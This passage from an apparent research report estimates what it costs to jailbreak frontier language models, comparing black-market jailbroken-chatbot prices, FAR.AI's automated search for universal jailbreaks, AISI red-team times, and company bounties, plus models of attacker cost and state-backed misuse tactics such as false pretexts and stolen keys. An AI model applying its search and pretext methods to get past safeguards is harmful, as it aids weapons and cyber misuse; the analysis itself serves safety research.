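Hughes and colleagues also suggest tracking prices over time as a rough measure of how well safeguards work. Their example is a service that made nude images of women without their consent, which in 2023 charged $1 for one picture and $75 for 90. A natural test came in early 2026, when Grok's image generator was producing sexualized images of real people with very few restrictions. If prices reflect the strength of safeguards, prices for such images should have fallen once customers could get them from Grok. Anyone with weekly price records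 from before and after could check whether they did.

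## Market prices compared with direct measurements

If the argument from prices is correct, a given kind of attacker can defeat a given safeguard for about the asking price. Researchers have also attacked leading models and recorded the money or time it took, and some AI companies offer rewards for jailbreaks. These figures come from outside the black market, so they provide a way to test the conclusion without relying on the argument's five premises.

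### What FAR.AI spent

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. More than 100 million combinations are possible, so they drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. They tested all 1,500 on leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now called SpaceXAI) in two rounds in the summer of 2026.

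The test requests covered five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it got answers to at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and if it passed that round too, they tried it on the full set of 72. A combination that succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 (75%) counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

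Software graded the answers. Compared with human graders, it marked a failure as a success only 2.3% of the time but missed 23.6% of successes, so the models may be somewhat easier to break than the results suggest. The software did not check whether the answers were correct.

Of the 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one domain and 18 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. None were universal in any domain for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Spending per jailbreak found was $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, which implies total spending of about $3,650 and $5,000. For cyberattacks alone, the figure for Grok was $24. This can be lower than the overall figure because a jailbreak that works in three domains counts only once in the overall average.

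The $58 that *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives for Grok is not the cost of getting Grok's help with a biological weapon. It describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that works in every domain, but the technical report doesn't support this. A jailbreak had to be universal in only one domain to count, and none of the random combinations was universal in biology for any of the four models.

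A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues also estimated what this would cost somebody who tries each candidate on eight requests, discards it if it fails on more than half, and tests the survivors on 103 requests in total to be reasonably sure that they are universal. In simplified form, the expected cost is

C = c × (8 + 95s) × R / u

where c is the cost of one attempt, s the share of candidates that survive the first test, u the share that the attacker confirms as universal, and R a correction for near-duplicates. Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, 10% of candidates survive, 2% are universal and there are no near-duplicates (R = 1). The attacker makes 17.5 attempts per candidate on average and goes through 50 candidates, for a total of about $88. Without the quick first test, it would cost $515.

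The correction for near-duplicates raises the estimate when successful jailbreaks resemble each other. The correction is debatable, because someone who picks candidates at random will find one of ten similar jailbreaks as quickly as one of ten different ones. Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to block all ten with one fix.

| Estimate | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
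|---|---|---|---|
| Average spending per jailbreak found | $58 | $278 | None found |
| One jailbreak, with a quick first test | $102 to $206 | $307 to $581 | More than $14,200 |
| One jailbreak, testing every candidate in full | $719 to $954 | $1,900 to $6,200 | More than $14,200 |

The ranges in the table show the differences between domains, excluding biology for Grok and Gemini. The dollar amounts depend heavily on the method. Cyberattacks are Grok's cheapest domain by average spending, at $24, but its most expensive by the second method, at $206. The models ranked in the same order under every set of assumptions Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the dollar amounts.

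These estimates all cover model use but not the labor of building the software. FAR.AI warns that the estimates are not market prices and that a skilled attacker may do better. Of the 500 combinations the red-teamer chose by hand, 77% were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 46% for Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of randomly chosen combinations.

### What a failed search shows

The figure of more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a censored observation, meaning that the search ended without a success and gives only a lower bound. If an attacker tries 1,000 random candidates and none works, the true share that work could still be as high as about 0.3%, because a search of that size would fail 5% of the time at that rate. The attacker would then need to try about 333 candidates on average to find one that works. Timm and colleagues converted a limit of this kind into dollars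 and got $14,200.

The limit depends on how many candidates the researchers tried. If they had tried ten times as many and still found nothing, the limit would have been $142,000, although the model would be no harder to break. Grok has the same $14,200 limit in biology, so the limit isn't evidence that Fable 5 is stronger than Grok there. The limit is also the same with and without the quick first test, although that test makes Grok and Gemini roughly five to eleven times cheaper to break. For an attacker who uses the test, the true limit may therefore be well below $14,200.

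The limit applies to average spending, so a lucky attacker could spend less. If the average were exactly $14,200, about one attacker in four would succeed before spending $4,300.

Most importantly, the limit applies only to random combinations of FAR.AI's techniques. The researchers left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because these cost more to run. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI, which Gleave runs, found no such jailbreak in its own search.

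### How long experts take

AISI's red team reports its results in hours. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reports that the team needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement.

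But the ten minutes were for a public attack that the team already knew, so they are closer to the time needed to acquire an attack. The seven hours seem to have been spent mostly on discovering one. Part of the 40-fold difference may therefore come from comparing two different tasks. The longer time is still an obstacle for attackers if public methods stop working, as many forum members in the Cambridge study complained they had.

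The time needed to get past safeguards also depends on what the attacker wants. On one model, Davies needed about five hours to get past the safeguards on biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Across companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". The team had broken every model it tried.

The most recent public figure seems to come from The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which reports that getting hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, probably GPT-5.5, took about six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied.

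FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.5, and none of the 1,500 combinations it tried was a universal jailbreak. At $100 an hour, six hours of work costs $600 for one person or $3,000 for a team of five. Both are far below $14,200, so a model can still be fairly cheap for experts to break even if FAR.AI's search finds no universal jailbreak. But the six hours exclude the two years the team had already spent developing attacks. A novice without those attacks might need weeks or never succeed.

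A time like AISI's could go into Clymer and colleagues' safety case without being converted from dollars. But the attacker in that safety case is a novice, and AISI's hours are for experts, so they probably underestimate how long the attacker would need, unless the novice can get the experts' jailbreak.

### Bounties

A bounty is a reward a company pays people for reporting flaws in its product. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised its bounty for a universal biology jailbreak of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 from $25,000 to $50,000 and made the program permanent. Anthropic says it offered up to $15,000 in 2024. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced rewards of up to $25,000 for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company also accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5 but doesn't pay for them.

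The companies and FAR.AI mean different things by "universal". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required one prompt to get answers to all five test questions without triggering moderation. FAR.AI requires a jailbreak to work on at least 75% of requests. A jailbreak that just meets that minimum would get all five answers only 24% of the time, if each question is an independent trial. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got answers to all ten of its questions and $10,000 for getting them with several prompts, so OpenAI was willing to pay $15,000 more for a jailbreak that an attacker could reuse.

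A paid bounty shows that the jailbreak exists but, like any exclusive sale, sets at most an upper bound on the cost of finding it. An unclaimed bounty could provide the lower bound that Schechter wanted, if enough skilled people try to win it.

OpenAI's bounty is weak evidence of this kind. Under the 2026 terms, only the first person to succeed would receive the full $25,000. If the $50,000 reward works the same way, a tester with a one-in-ten chance of winning can expect $5,000 on average, which pays for 50 hours at $100 an hour. If nobody wins, the reason may only be that testers expected to need more than 50 hours. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all findings, so outsiders may never learn whether anyone has claimed the money. The increase to $50,000 could mean that nobody succeeded at $25,000, or just that OpenAI wanted more people to apply.

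A bounty also differs from a criminal price in several ways, and they don't all push in the same direction:

- Testers in a bounty program have the company's permission. Criminal sellers risk arrest, so they may want more money for the same jailbreak.
- OpenAI and Anthropic choose who can take part in their weapons programs. Somebody they turn away cannot earn the $50,000 and might accept much less from a criminal.
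- Participants agree to keep their findings secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that this puts some skilled people off, so the reward has to pay for silence as well as work.
- The company decides whether a submission qualifies, by rules that testers can't see. A criminal buyer may be even less reliable, but a seller can ask to be paid first.
- Some people mainly want recognition. They may publish a jailbreak on social media for nothing, which lowers its market price without making it any easier to discover.

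The company also buys the jailbreak to block it, whereas criminals want to use the one they buy. A seller who can keep a jailbreak secret can go on renting it out. The rough calculation for Kriminal's cheapest plan leaves about $6 per customer. At that rate, a seller would need more than 8,000 monthly subscriptions to earn as much as OpenAI's reward, so anyone who can qualify for the reward has little reason to sell subscriptions instead.

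People who find jailbreaks for Grok or Gemini can't collect a reward from the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that SpaceXAI and Google exclude jailbreaks from their reward programs. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Grok jailbreaks may be cheap partly because criminals have no legitimate buyers to compete with.

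### The figures side by side

The table puts the main figures in dollars, using $100 an hour for expert time.

| Source | Amount | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|
| Kriminal, cheapest paid plan | $12.99 a month | About 200 messages to a jailbroken Grok, including the account |
| Xanthorox | $300 a month | Use of a jailbroken Gemini and other models, including the accounts |
| Timm and colleagues, Grok 4.5 | $58 to $206 | Enough model use to find a universal jailbreak, with the software already built |
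| Timm and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 to $581 | The same |
| Timm and colleagues, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | More than $14,200 | A search that found nothing |
| AISI, probably GPT-5.5 | $600 per person | Six hours of work by experts who already have their own methods |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | $50,000 | A new biology jailbreak and the finder's silence |

The largest amount is almost 4,000 times the smallest, but the figures are compatible because they cover different things. Kriminal's customers share a jailbreak that somebody has already found, FAR.AI paid to look for new ones, and OpenAI wants one that works on a much better-defended model and for a much more dangerous subject.

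Kriminal is the only case where a market price and a direct measurement concern roughly the same thing, since its customers want help with cybercrime and FAR.AI measured Grok's cyber safeguards. A rough calculation from Kriminal's price put upper limits of $300 to $36,000 on the cost of finding its jailbreak, depending on the number of subscribers and how long the jailbreak lasted. FAR.AI's estimate of $24 to $206 is below all of these limits. But the price would also be consistent with a jailbreak that cost a hundred times more than FAR.AI's estimate, so the agreement only weakly supports using prices to measure discovery costs.

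Prices are more useful for estimating acquisition cost. If the service works, Kriminal's $12.99 is probably a more realistic figure than $58 for a novice who wants simple malicious code and doesn't have FAR.AI's software.

### Whether the market ranks models correctly

Even if prices are poor estimates of cost, there is some sign that the market shows which models are easiest to break. Of the recent services that researchers have traced to commercial models, Kriminal and one version of WormGPT ran on Grok, which FAR.AI found cheapest to break. Xanthorox and KawaiiGPT relied at least partly on Gemini, the second cheapest. Kriminal may also use Claude.

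If each of these four operators had picked one of the four companies at random, the chance that all of them would pick xAI or Google would be one in 16. This suggests that the choices were not random, but four services is a very small sample, and some use several models. Researchers may also find it easier to trace careless operators, who may prefer models that are easy to jailbreak.

Other direct tests support FAR.AI's ranking for the models of that period. 0DIN, a company that collects jailbreaks from researchers, listed Grok in its *LLM Security Rankings* as the most frequently jailbroken model family over six months, followed by Google's Flash. In July 2026, F5 Labs (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 a security score of 93.08 and Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25.

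However, the ranking can change quickly. A later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 third, with a score of 93.31, ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. An analyst who concluded from Kriminal that "Grok" is weak could easily be wrong about the next version. The WormGPT version is even less relevant to a test of Grok 4.5, because its seller began offering it in February 2025.

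A single setting can affect a model's resistance to attack as much as its version does. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tested 15 commercial models with multi-message attacks, which succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time depending on the model. Turning on extended reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate by about 45 percentage points. A customer of a criminal chatbot can't see which setting the operator uses.

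Operators may also choose Grok for reasons unrelated to how easily it can be jailbroken, and the cost of access alone could be enough. Suppose Grok costs an operator 2 cents a message and a rival model costs 6 cents. A customer who sends 200 messages a month would then cost $8 more to serve with the rival. FAR.AI's averages for Grok and Gemini differ by $220, which is $4.40 per customer for an operator with 50 customers for one month, and 22 cents per customer per month for an operator with 500 customers for two months. An operator could therefore sensibly pick a model that is harder to jailbreak if it is cheaper to run.

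Sign-up rules and the speed of bans could matter too. Criminals can replace banned accounts more easily if a company asks for less identification, and they need fewer replacements if it is slow to ban accounts. These are differences in safeguards, but FAR.AI's test doesn't measure them. If criminals prefer Grok because their accounts last longer, Grok would rank as the weakest model both in the market and in FAR.AI's test, but for different reasons.

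Black-market prices are a poor guide to how hard each model is to break. KawaiiGPT is free and Xanthorox costs $300 a month, but both have used Gemini, so ranking models by price would make Gemini both the cheapest and the most expensive to break. Kriminal charges only 50% more for what it calls Claude than for Grok, while FAR.AI's figures for Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 differ by a factor of more than 200. Even if Kriminal's Claude is real, it may be an older version, or one that refuses most of what customers ask.

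### What prices add to a direct test

When a direct test has found a cheap jailbreak, a market price adds little to estimates of what it costs to find one. FAR.AI needed only a few thousand dollars per model to produce an estimate with known assumptions, while Kriminal's price is consistent with a very wide range of costs.

Market data are more useful when direct tests find nothing. FAR.AI's results can't distinguish Claude Fable 5 from GPT-5.6 Sol, because both are above the limit. If a researcher bought a jailbreak for one of them for $2,000 and it worked on most harmful requests, that would show that a jailbreak can be acquired for much less than FAR.AI's result suggests. The researcher would have to check which model was answering, because Anthropic says the weaker Opus 4.8 takes over when Fable 5's filters detect a cyber request. A buyer could therefore get answers to cyber questions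 without getting Fable 5's abilities.

Direct tests also go out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared less than two months after FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that, on its own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests and Sol refuses 59%. An advertisement for a jailbreak of a new model can appear before an independent test, which gives researchers a reason to test that model sooner. The advertisement can't replace the test, since scammers can advertise just as quickly as sellers who have a working jailbreak.

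Researchers would learn the most by buying access to a criminal service and running FAR.AI's test requests through it. At Kriminal's price of 10 cents a message, the 72 cyber requests would cost $7.20. If the service answered at least 54 of them, the researchers would know what a novice has to pay for a universal cyber jailbreak of the model behind it. They could repeat the test whenever the price, the model or the safeguards changed.

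## What prices show about well-resourced attackers

The fifth premise of the argument from prices is that the attacker in the risk model faces the price researchers see. This is doubtful for an intelligence agency, which can use its own specialists, and for someone planning a biological weapon, who may find nothing suitable on sale.

### The cheaper of two routes

An attacker can find a way past a safeguard alone or buy one. If attackers choose the cheaper route, the acquisition cost is

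C = min(F, B)

where F is what it would cost this particular attacker to find a circumvention and B is the full cost of buying one:

B = p/d + s + x

Here p/d is the expected outlay (the asking price divided by the delivery rate), s is the cost of finding a seller and learning to use the product, and x is the expected loss from arrest, exposure, and any fraud beyond the lost payment. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one such fraud, in which a group offered cheap access to Claude, secretly sent requests to a different model, and stole customers' Anthropic logins.

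The table applies the formula to an amateur and a state team, using invented numbers. Both can buy the same jailbreak for $60, and 70% of orders arrive.

| | Amateur | State team |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one alone (F) | 200 hours at $25 = $5,000 | 16 hours at $100 = $1,600 |
| Expected outlay (p/d) | $86 | $86 |
| Search and learning (s) | 20 hours at $25 = $500 | 10 hours at $100 = $1,000 |
| Exposure (x) | 1% chance of losing $10,000 = $100 | 1% chance of losing $500,000 = $5,000 |
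| Buying one (B) | $686 | $6,086 |
| Acquisition cost (C) | $686 | $1,600 |

The state team has more to lose because a seller who turns out to be an informer could ruin an operation that took months to prepare.

If the price rises to $600, the amateur's cost more than doubles, to $1,457, but the state team still pays $1,600. The state team would do better to find its own jailbreak even if the seller charged nothing. Above about $3,080, further price increases don't affect the amateur either, because 200 hours of searching is cheaper than buying.

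The state team can use a jailbreak from a public web page without dealing with a seller. If it can find and test one in two hours, the team's cost falls from $1,600 to $200. Free publication can therefore help attackers who would ignore any paid offer.

The formula simplifies the choice. Attackers don't know F in advance, and a novice may search for 200 hours and find nothing. Attackers can also mix the two routes, since safeguards come in layers. A team that buys accounts for $50 and writes its own jailbreak for $1,600 spends $1,650. Its costs then depend on the market price of accounts but not on that of jailbreaks.

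### Ceilings without floors

A genuine public offer sets a maximum cost for every attacker who is able and willing to use it, because C can't be larger than B. But a high price doesn't guarantee a high cost for any attacker, because it raises B without changing F. Even if nobody sold a jailbreak, the state team in the example would still need only $1,600.

To estimate a skilled team's minimum cost of defeating safeguards, an analyst would need evidence that similar teams had tried and failed, but the available evidence suggests that they succeed. By 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's red team had broken every model it had tried, and a later success against what was probably GPT-5.5 took about six hours.

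Whether an attacker can use an offer depends partly on the market's entry rules. The administrators of the Russian exploit market that Allodi studied began vetting applicants after police arrested a prominent member in 2013. Applicants had to show that they controlled identities on related Russian hacking forums and had been active there. Campobasso and colleagues had to answer questions about penetration testing (authorized hacking to find weaknesses) to join one forum, though generic answers about their motives were enough.

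The entry rules of closed markets favor people with technical skills, the right language and time to build a false identity. An intelligence agency may have all three. A price from a closed market can therefore be the most an agency would have to pay, but it is irrelevant to an amateur who can't get in.

### Budgets at five levels of capability

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale of attackers that the research organization RAND published in 2024. The scale has five "operational capacity" levels, each defined by the people, time and money available for one operation. The last column of the table shows how much of each level's budget a $5,000 jailbreak would use.

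| Level | Examples | People and time | Maximum budget | Share spent on a $5,000 jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person, several days | $1,000 | 500% |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | 50% |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organizations | Ten people, several months | $1 million | 0.5% |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups | 100 people, a year | $10 million | 0.05% |
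| OC5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, years | $1 billion | 0.0005% |

A $5,000 price would stop an OC1 attacker and might deter an OC2 attacker, who needs money for the rest of the operation. It hardly matters to attackers at OC3 and above. Even the $14,200 that FAR.AI gives as a minimum for the best-defended models is 1.4% of an OC3 budget. Prices are therefore most informative about the least-resourced attackers, and even a large increase may make no difference to the best-resourced.

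RAND designed the scale for attacks on organizations, so it fits jailbreaking imperfectly. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case has up to $30,000, three times the OC2 budget, but little or no experience in the field. Market prices matter a lot to such novices because they can afford to buy a jailbreak but would struggle to find one on their own.

More capable attackers also have options that aren't sold on any forum. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways of stealing an AI company's secrets, including bribing employees and getting an agent hired. Many of these also work for stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. A state that stole the weights could run the model on its own computers, without the developer's filters, monitoring or account checks, and try to remove the trained refusals. The theft might cost millions of dollars, regardless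 of the price of jailbreaks on forums.

### Private brokers

The trade in software flaws shows how little an open market can reveal about what states buy. The most valuable flaws are "zero-days", which the software's maker doesn't yet know about. In a random sample of 50 posts about exploits, Allodi found 19 advertisements, only one of which offered a zero-day. That advertisement drew 44 replies but showed no sign of a sale.

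Hughes and colleagues note that new kinds of vulnerability come mostly from academics, private security companies and government agencies, and rarely from the criminal underground, which lacks the money and skills for research. Private brokers handle much of the trade between the first three groups, buying flaws from researchers and reselling them to governments.

Some brokers publish the prices they offer researchers for flaws that meet their conditions, as Crowdfense does for iPhone exploits. These lists don't show what the broker's customers pay, how many customers share a flaw, how often the broker pays the full amount, or what governments find with their own staff.

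In an invented example, a broker pays a researcher the published price of $2 million for a flaw and licenses it to five agencies for $600,000 each. The broker makes $1 million, and each agency gets the flaw for less than a third of the published price. An agency that wanted exclusive use would have to pay more than $2 million. An agency's cost can therefore be higher or lower than the published price.

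An agency may also be able to find flaws itself, and AI is making that easier. Anthropic describes an espionage operation by Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who had Claude search for flaws in security products and network devices around the clock. One automated workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Some may have been false alarms, but a group that can find even a few flaws this way has less need to buy them from a broker, and brokers' price lists don't include what it spends on finding them.

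If brokers sold jailbreaks in the same way, researchers who watch open forums would not see the trade. Jailbreaks might sell for less than phone exploits, though, because someone who uses one on a commercial model has to send every request to the model's developer, who may notice and block the jailbreak. A phone exploit can run without the phone's maker seeing anything, so it may last longer.

### How state-backed groups get access to models

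Public evidence about well-resourced attackers comes mostly from AI companies that caught state-backed groups using their products. These groups seem to rely on ordinary commercial models and fairly simple ways around the safeguards.

Some well-resourced attackers obtain AI accounts in bulk. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a China-linked group had tried to use a free public script that registers premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them. The script supposedly also handles CAPTCHAs and text-message checks. Another China-linked group, which targets governments mainly in South and Southeast Asia, used public software to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Criminal resellers do much the same for their customers, so these groups were in effect doing the resellers' work themselves instead of paying for it.

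To get past refusals, attackers often give the model a false reason for the request, a tactic that costs almost nothing to try. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in November 2025 that an Iranian group had posed as a student and a China-linked one as a contestant in a hacking competition. Google also said state-sponsored hackers from North Korea and other countries had tried to misuse AI. By May 2026, groups linked to China and North Korea were using AI to look for software vulnerabilities, and one of them told Gemini to act as a security expert.

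State-backed groups can also avoid using accounts with AI companies. According to 龙, Google's John Hultquist said that some break into companies' cloud servers and run their own AI models there, at the victims' expense. If the model is open, the group doesn't need an account with its developer, so the price of a stolen Claude account is irrelevant.

None of these examples involves a state-backed group buying a jailbreak. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in May that attackers had made no breakthrough in bypassing the core security logic of the leading models. In February, Google (2026) had said it had not seen advanced persistent threat groups (skilled, often state-backed hacking teams) attack those models directly. Private companies, however, often tried to copy Google's models by extracting information from them.

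This could mean that states find strong safeguards hard to defeat, that they rarely need to defeat them, or that their best methods go undetected. A group that sends thousands of repetitive requests, as the North Korean group APT45 did, is much easier to notice than one that uses a private jailbreak sparingly. Anthropic says it published its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) points out that the company gave no figures for the scale of misuse. Nobody outside these companies can therefore estimate what share of state-backed groups buy their access, and even the companies know only about the groups they catch.

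Like states, some individuals do without the market. Anthropic describes a lone French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys. The hacktivist had built a scanner to find keys that programmers had accidentally exposed, so the resale price of a stolen key didn't matter. Anthropic also argues that AI has narrowed the gap between individuals and well-resourced teams. If so, F is falling for attackers with few resources, and fewer of them will depend on sellers.

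### When cheap tools are good enough

Capable groups don't always build their own tools. The China-linked groups used public software to manage accounts, although they could presumably have written it themselves. A Russia-linked espionage group that targeted more than 20 organizations had its own malware, but used Claude to rebuild it when security products detected it. The group also used a free public library to help take over victims' WhatsApp accounts.

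Governments don't always need the best models either. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that every surveillance case in Anthropic's study involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, not the more powerful Fable or Mythos models. Much of the work was routine analysis that used to take teams of people.

Labor costs give even a state reason to use cheap tools. An OC4 operation has up to $10 million for 100 people for a year. If that has to cover their pay, each person costs at most $100,000 a year, or about $2,000 a week. A $60 product that saves a specialist a week of work is therefore worth buying if the purchase doesn't expose the operation. The 1% chance of a $500,000 loss in the earlier example would outweigh the saving, but a group that already has trusted suppliers may face a much smaller risk.

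The price of a common tool can be an upper limit on what a capable group or an amateur has to spend. If a $60 jailbreak is good enough for writing phishing emails, analysts estimating risk should not assume that a state has to spend $1,600 on the same job.

If a group spends $300 on a jailbreak, including the search and the risk, it presumably couldn't have made one for $100, unless it was also paying for something else. Anthropic points out that stolen credentials, for example, also give attackers cover, because the activity appears to come from the legitimate owner. A state might pay $300 for stolen access when it could open an account for $100, to make the operation harder to trace.

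If a capable group relies on a cheap product, closing the market will raise its costs, but only to what it would spend making its own. A group that pays $300 for a jailbreak and could make one for $1,600 would spend at most $1,300 more per jailbreak. An amateur who would need $5,000 to make one faces a much larger increase, and one who could never find a jailbreak alone may have to give up.

Attackers' use of cheap tools is weak evidence of whether a state could defeat a stronger safeguard. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models, apart from one case of someone copying a model's abilities. The models' safeguards may have deterred attackers, or older models may have been good enough for them. Attackers also had less time to work on the newer models, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

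A Russian-speaking criminal group wanted a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen ways of getting the model and attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, but never succeeded. This is some evidence that unreleased models are hard for criminals to reach. It doesn't show that they are as hard to reach for an intelligence agency, which could spend years placing an employee inside one of those companies.

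### Attackers with rare aims

Someone who wants help with a biological weapon has a different problem from the amateur or the state team, because there are so few potential buyers that there may be no seller.

There is also no standard product to price. Two attackers may need answers to different questions, and the AI Security Institute's tests showed that safeguards on biology can be much stronger than those on other subjects.

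Asking for such a jailbreak is also dangerous. Let w be the chance that a particular seller supplies one that works, and i the chance that the seller is an informer or reports the buyer. If neither happens, the buyer tries another seller. The chance of getting a working jailbreak before being reported is

w / (w + i)

In an invented example, a fraudster who faces w = 0.7 and i = 0.02 succeeds 97% of the time. An attacker who asks for help with a biological weapon might face w = 0.05 and i = 0.10, and would succeed only a third of the time and be reported to the police the other two thirds. At those odds, even a $60 asking price would matter very little compared with the risk of being reported.

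Many criminal sellers would also have reason to refuse customers who ask about pathogens. Xanthorox's operator doesn't tolerate phishing sites, and such customers could attract far more attention than phishing does.

The attacker can reduce the danger by hiding their purpose and buying a general-purpose jailbreak or chatbot subscription. The price is then a ceiling on the cost of defeating safeguards only if the product works on the questions the attacker needs answered. FAR.AI's results suggest that it often won't, since none of its random combinations was universal in biology for any of the four models. A cheap jailbreak that falls short of FAR.AI's 75% standard could still get a few important questions answered.

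An attacker can avoid both the seller and the AI company by downloading an openly available model with its refusals removed. Defeating the safeguards then costs very little. The main limits are how much knowledge the model contains and whether the attacker can tell a correct answer from a wrong one, and jailbreak prices give no information about either.

A terrorist organization at OC3 could afford to hire someone to break a commercial model's biological safeguards, but recruiting a specialist is as dangerous as approaching a seller. The specialist may also be able to earn money legally. OpenAI offers up to $50,000 for a universal biology jailbreak of some of its models, so a specialist who qualifies would probably want considerably more from a terrorist. The bounty therefore raises the price for a group that has to buy a jailbreak, but not for one that already has a capable jailbreaker among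 its members, whose cost depends on F.
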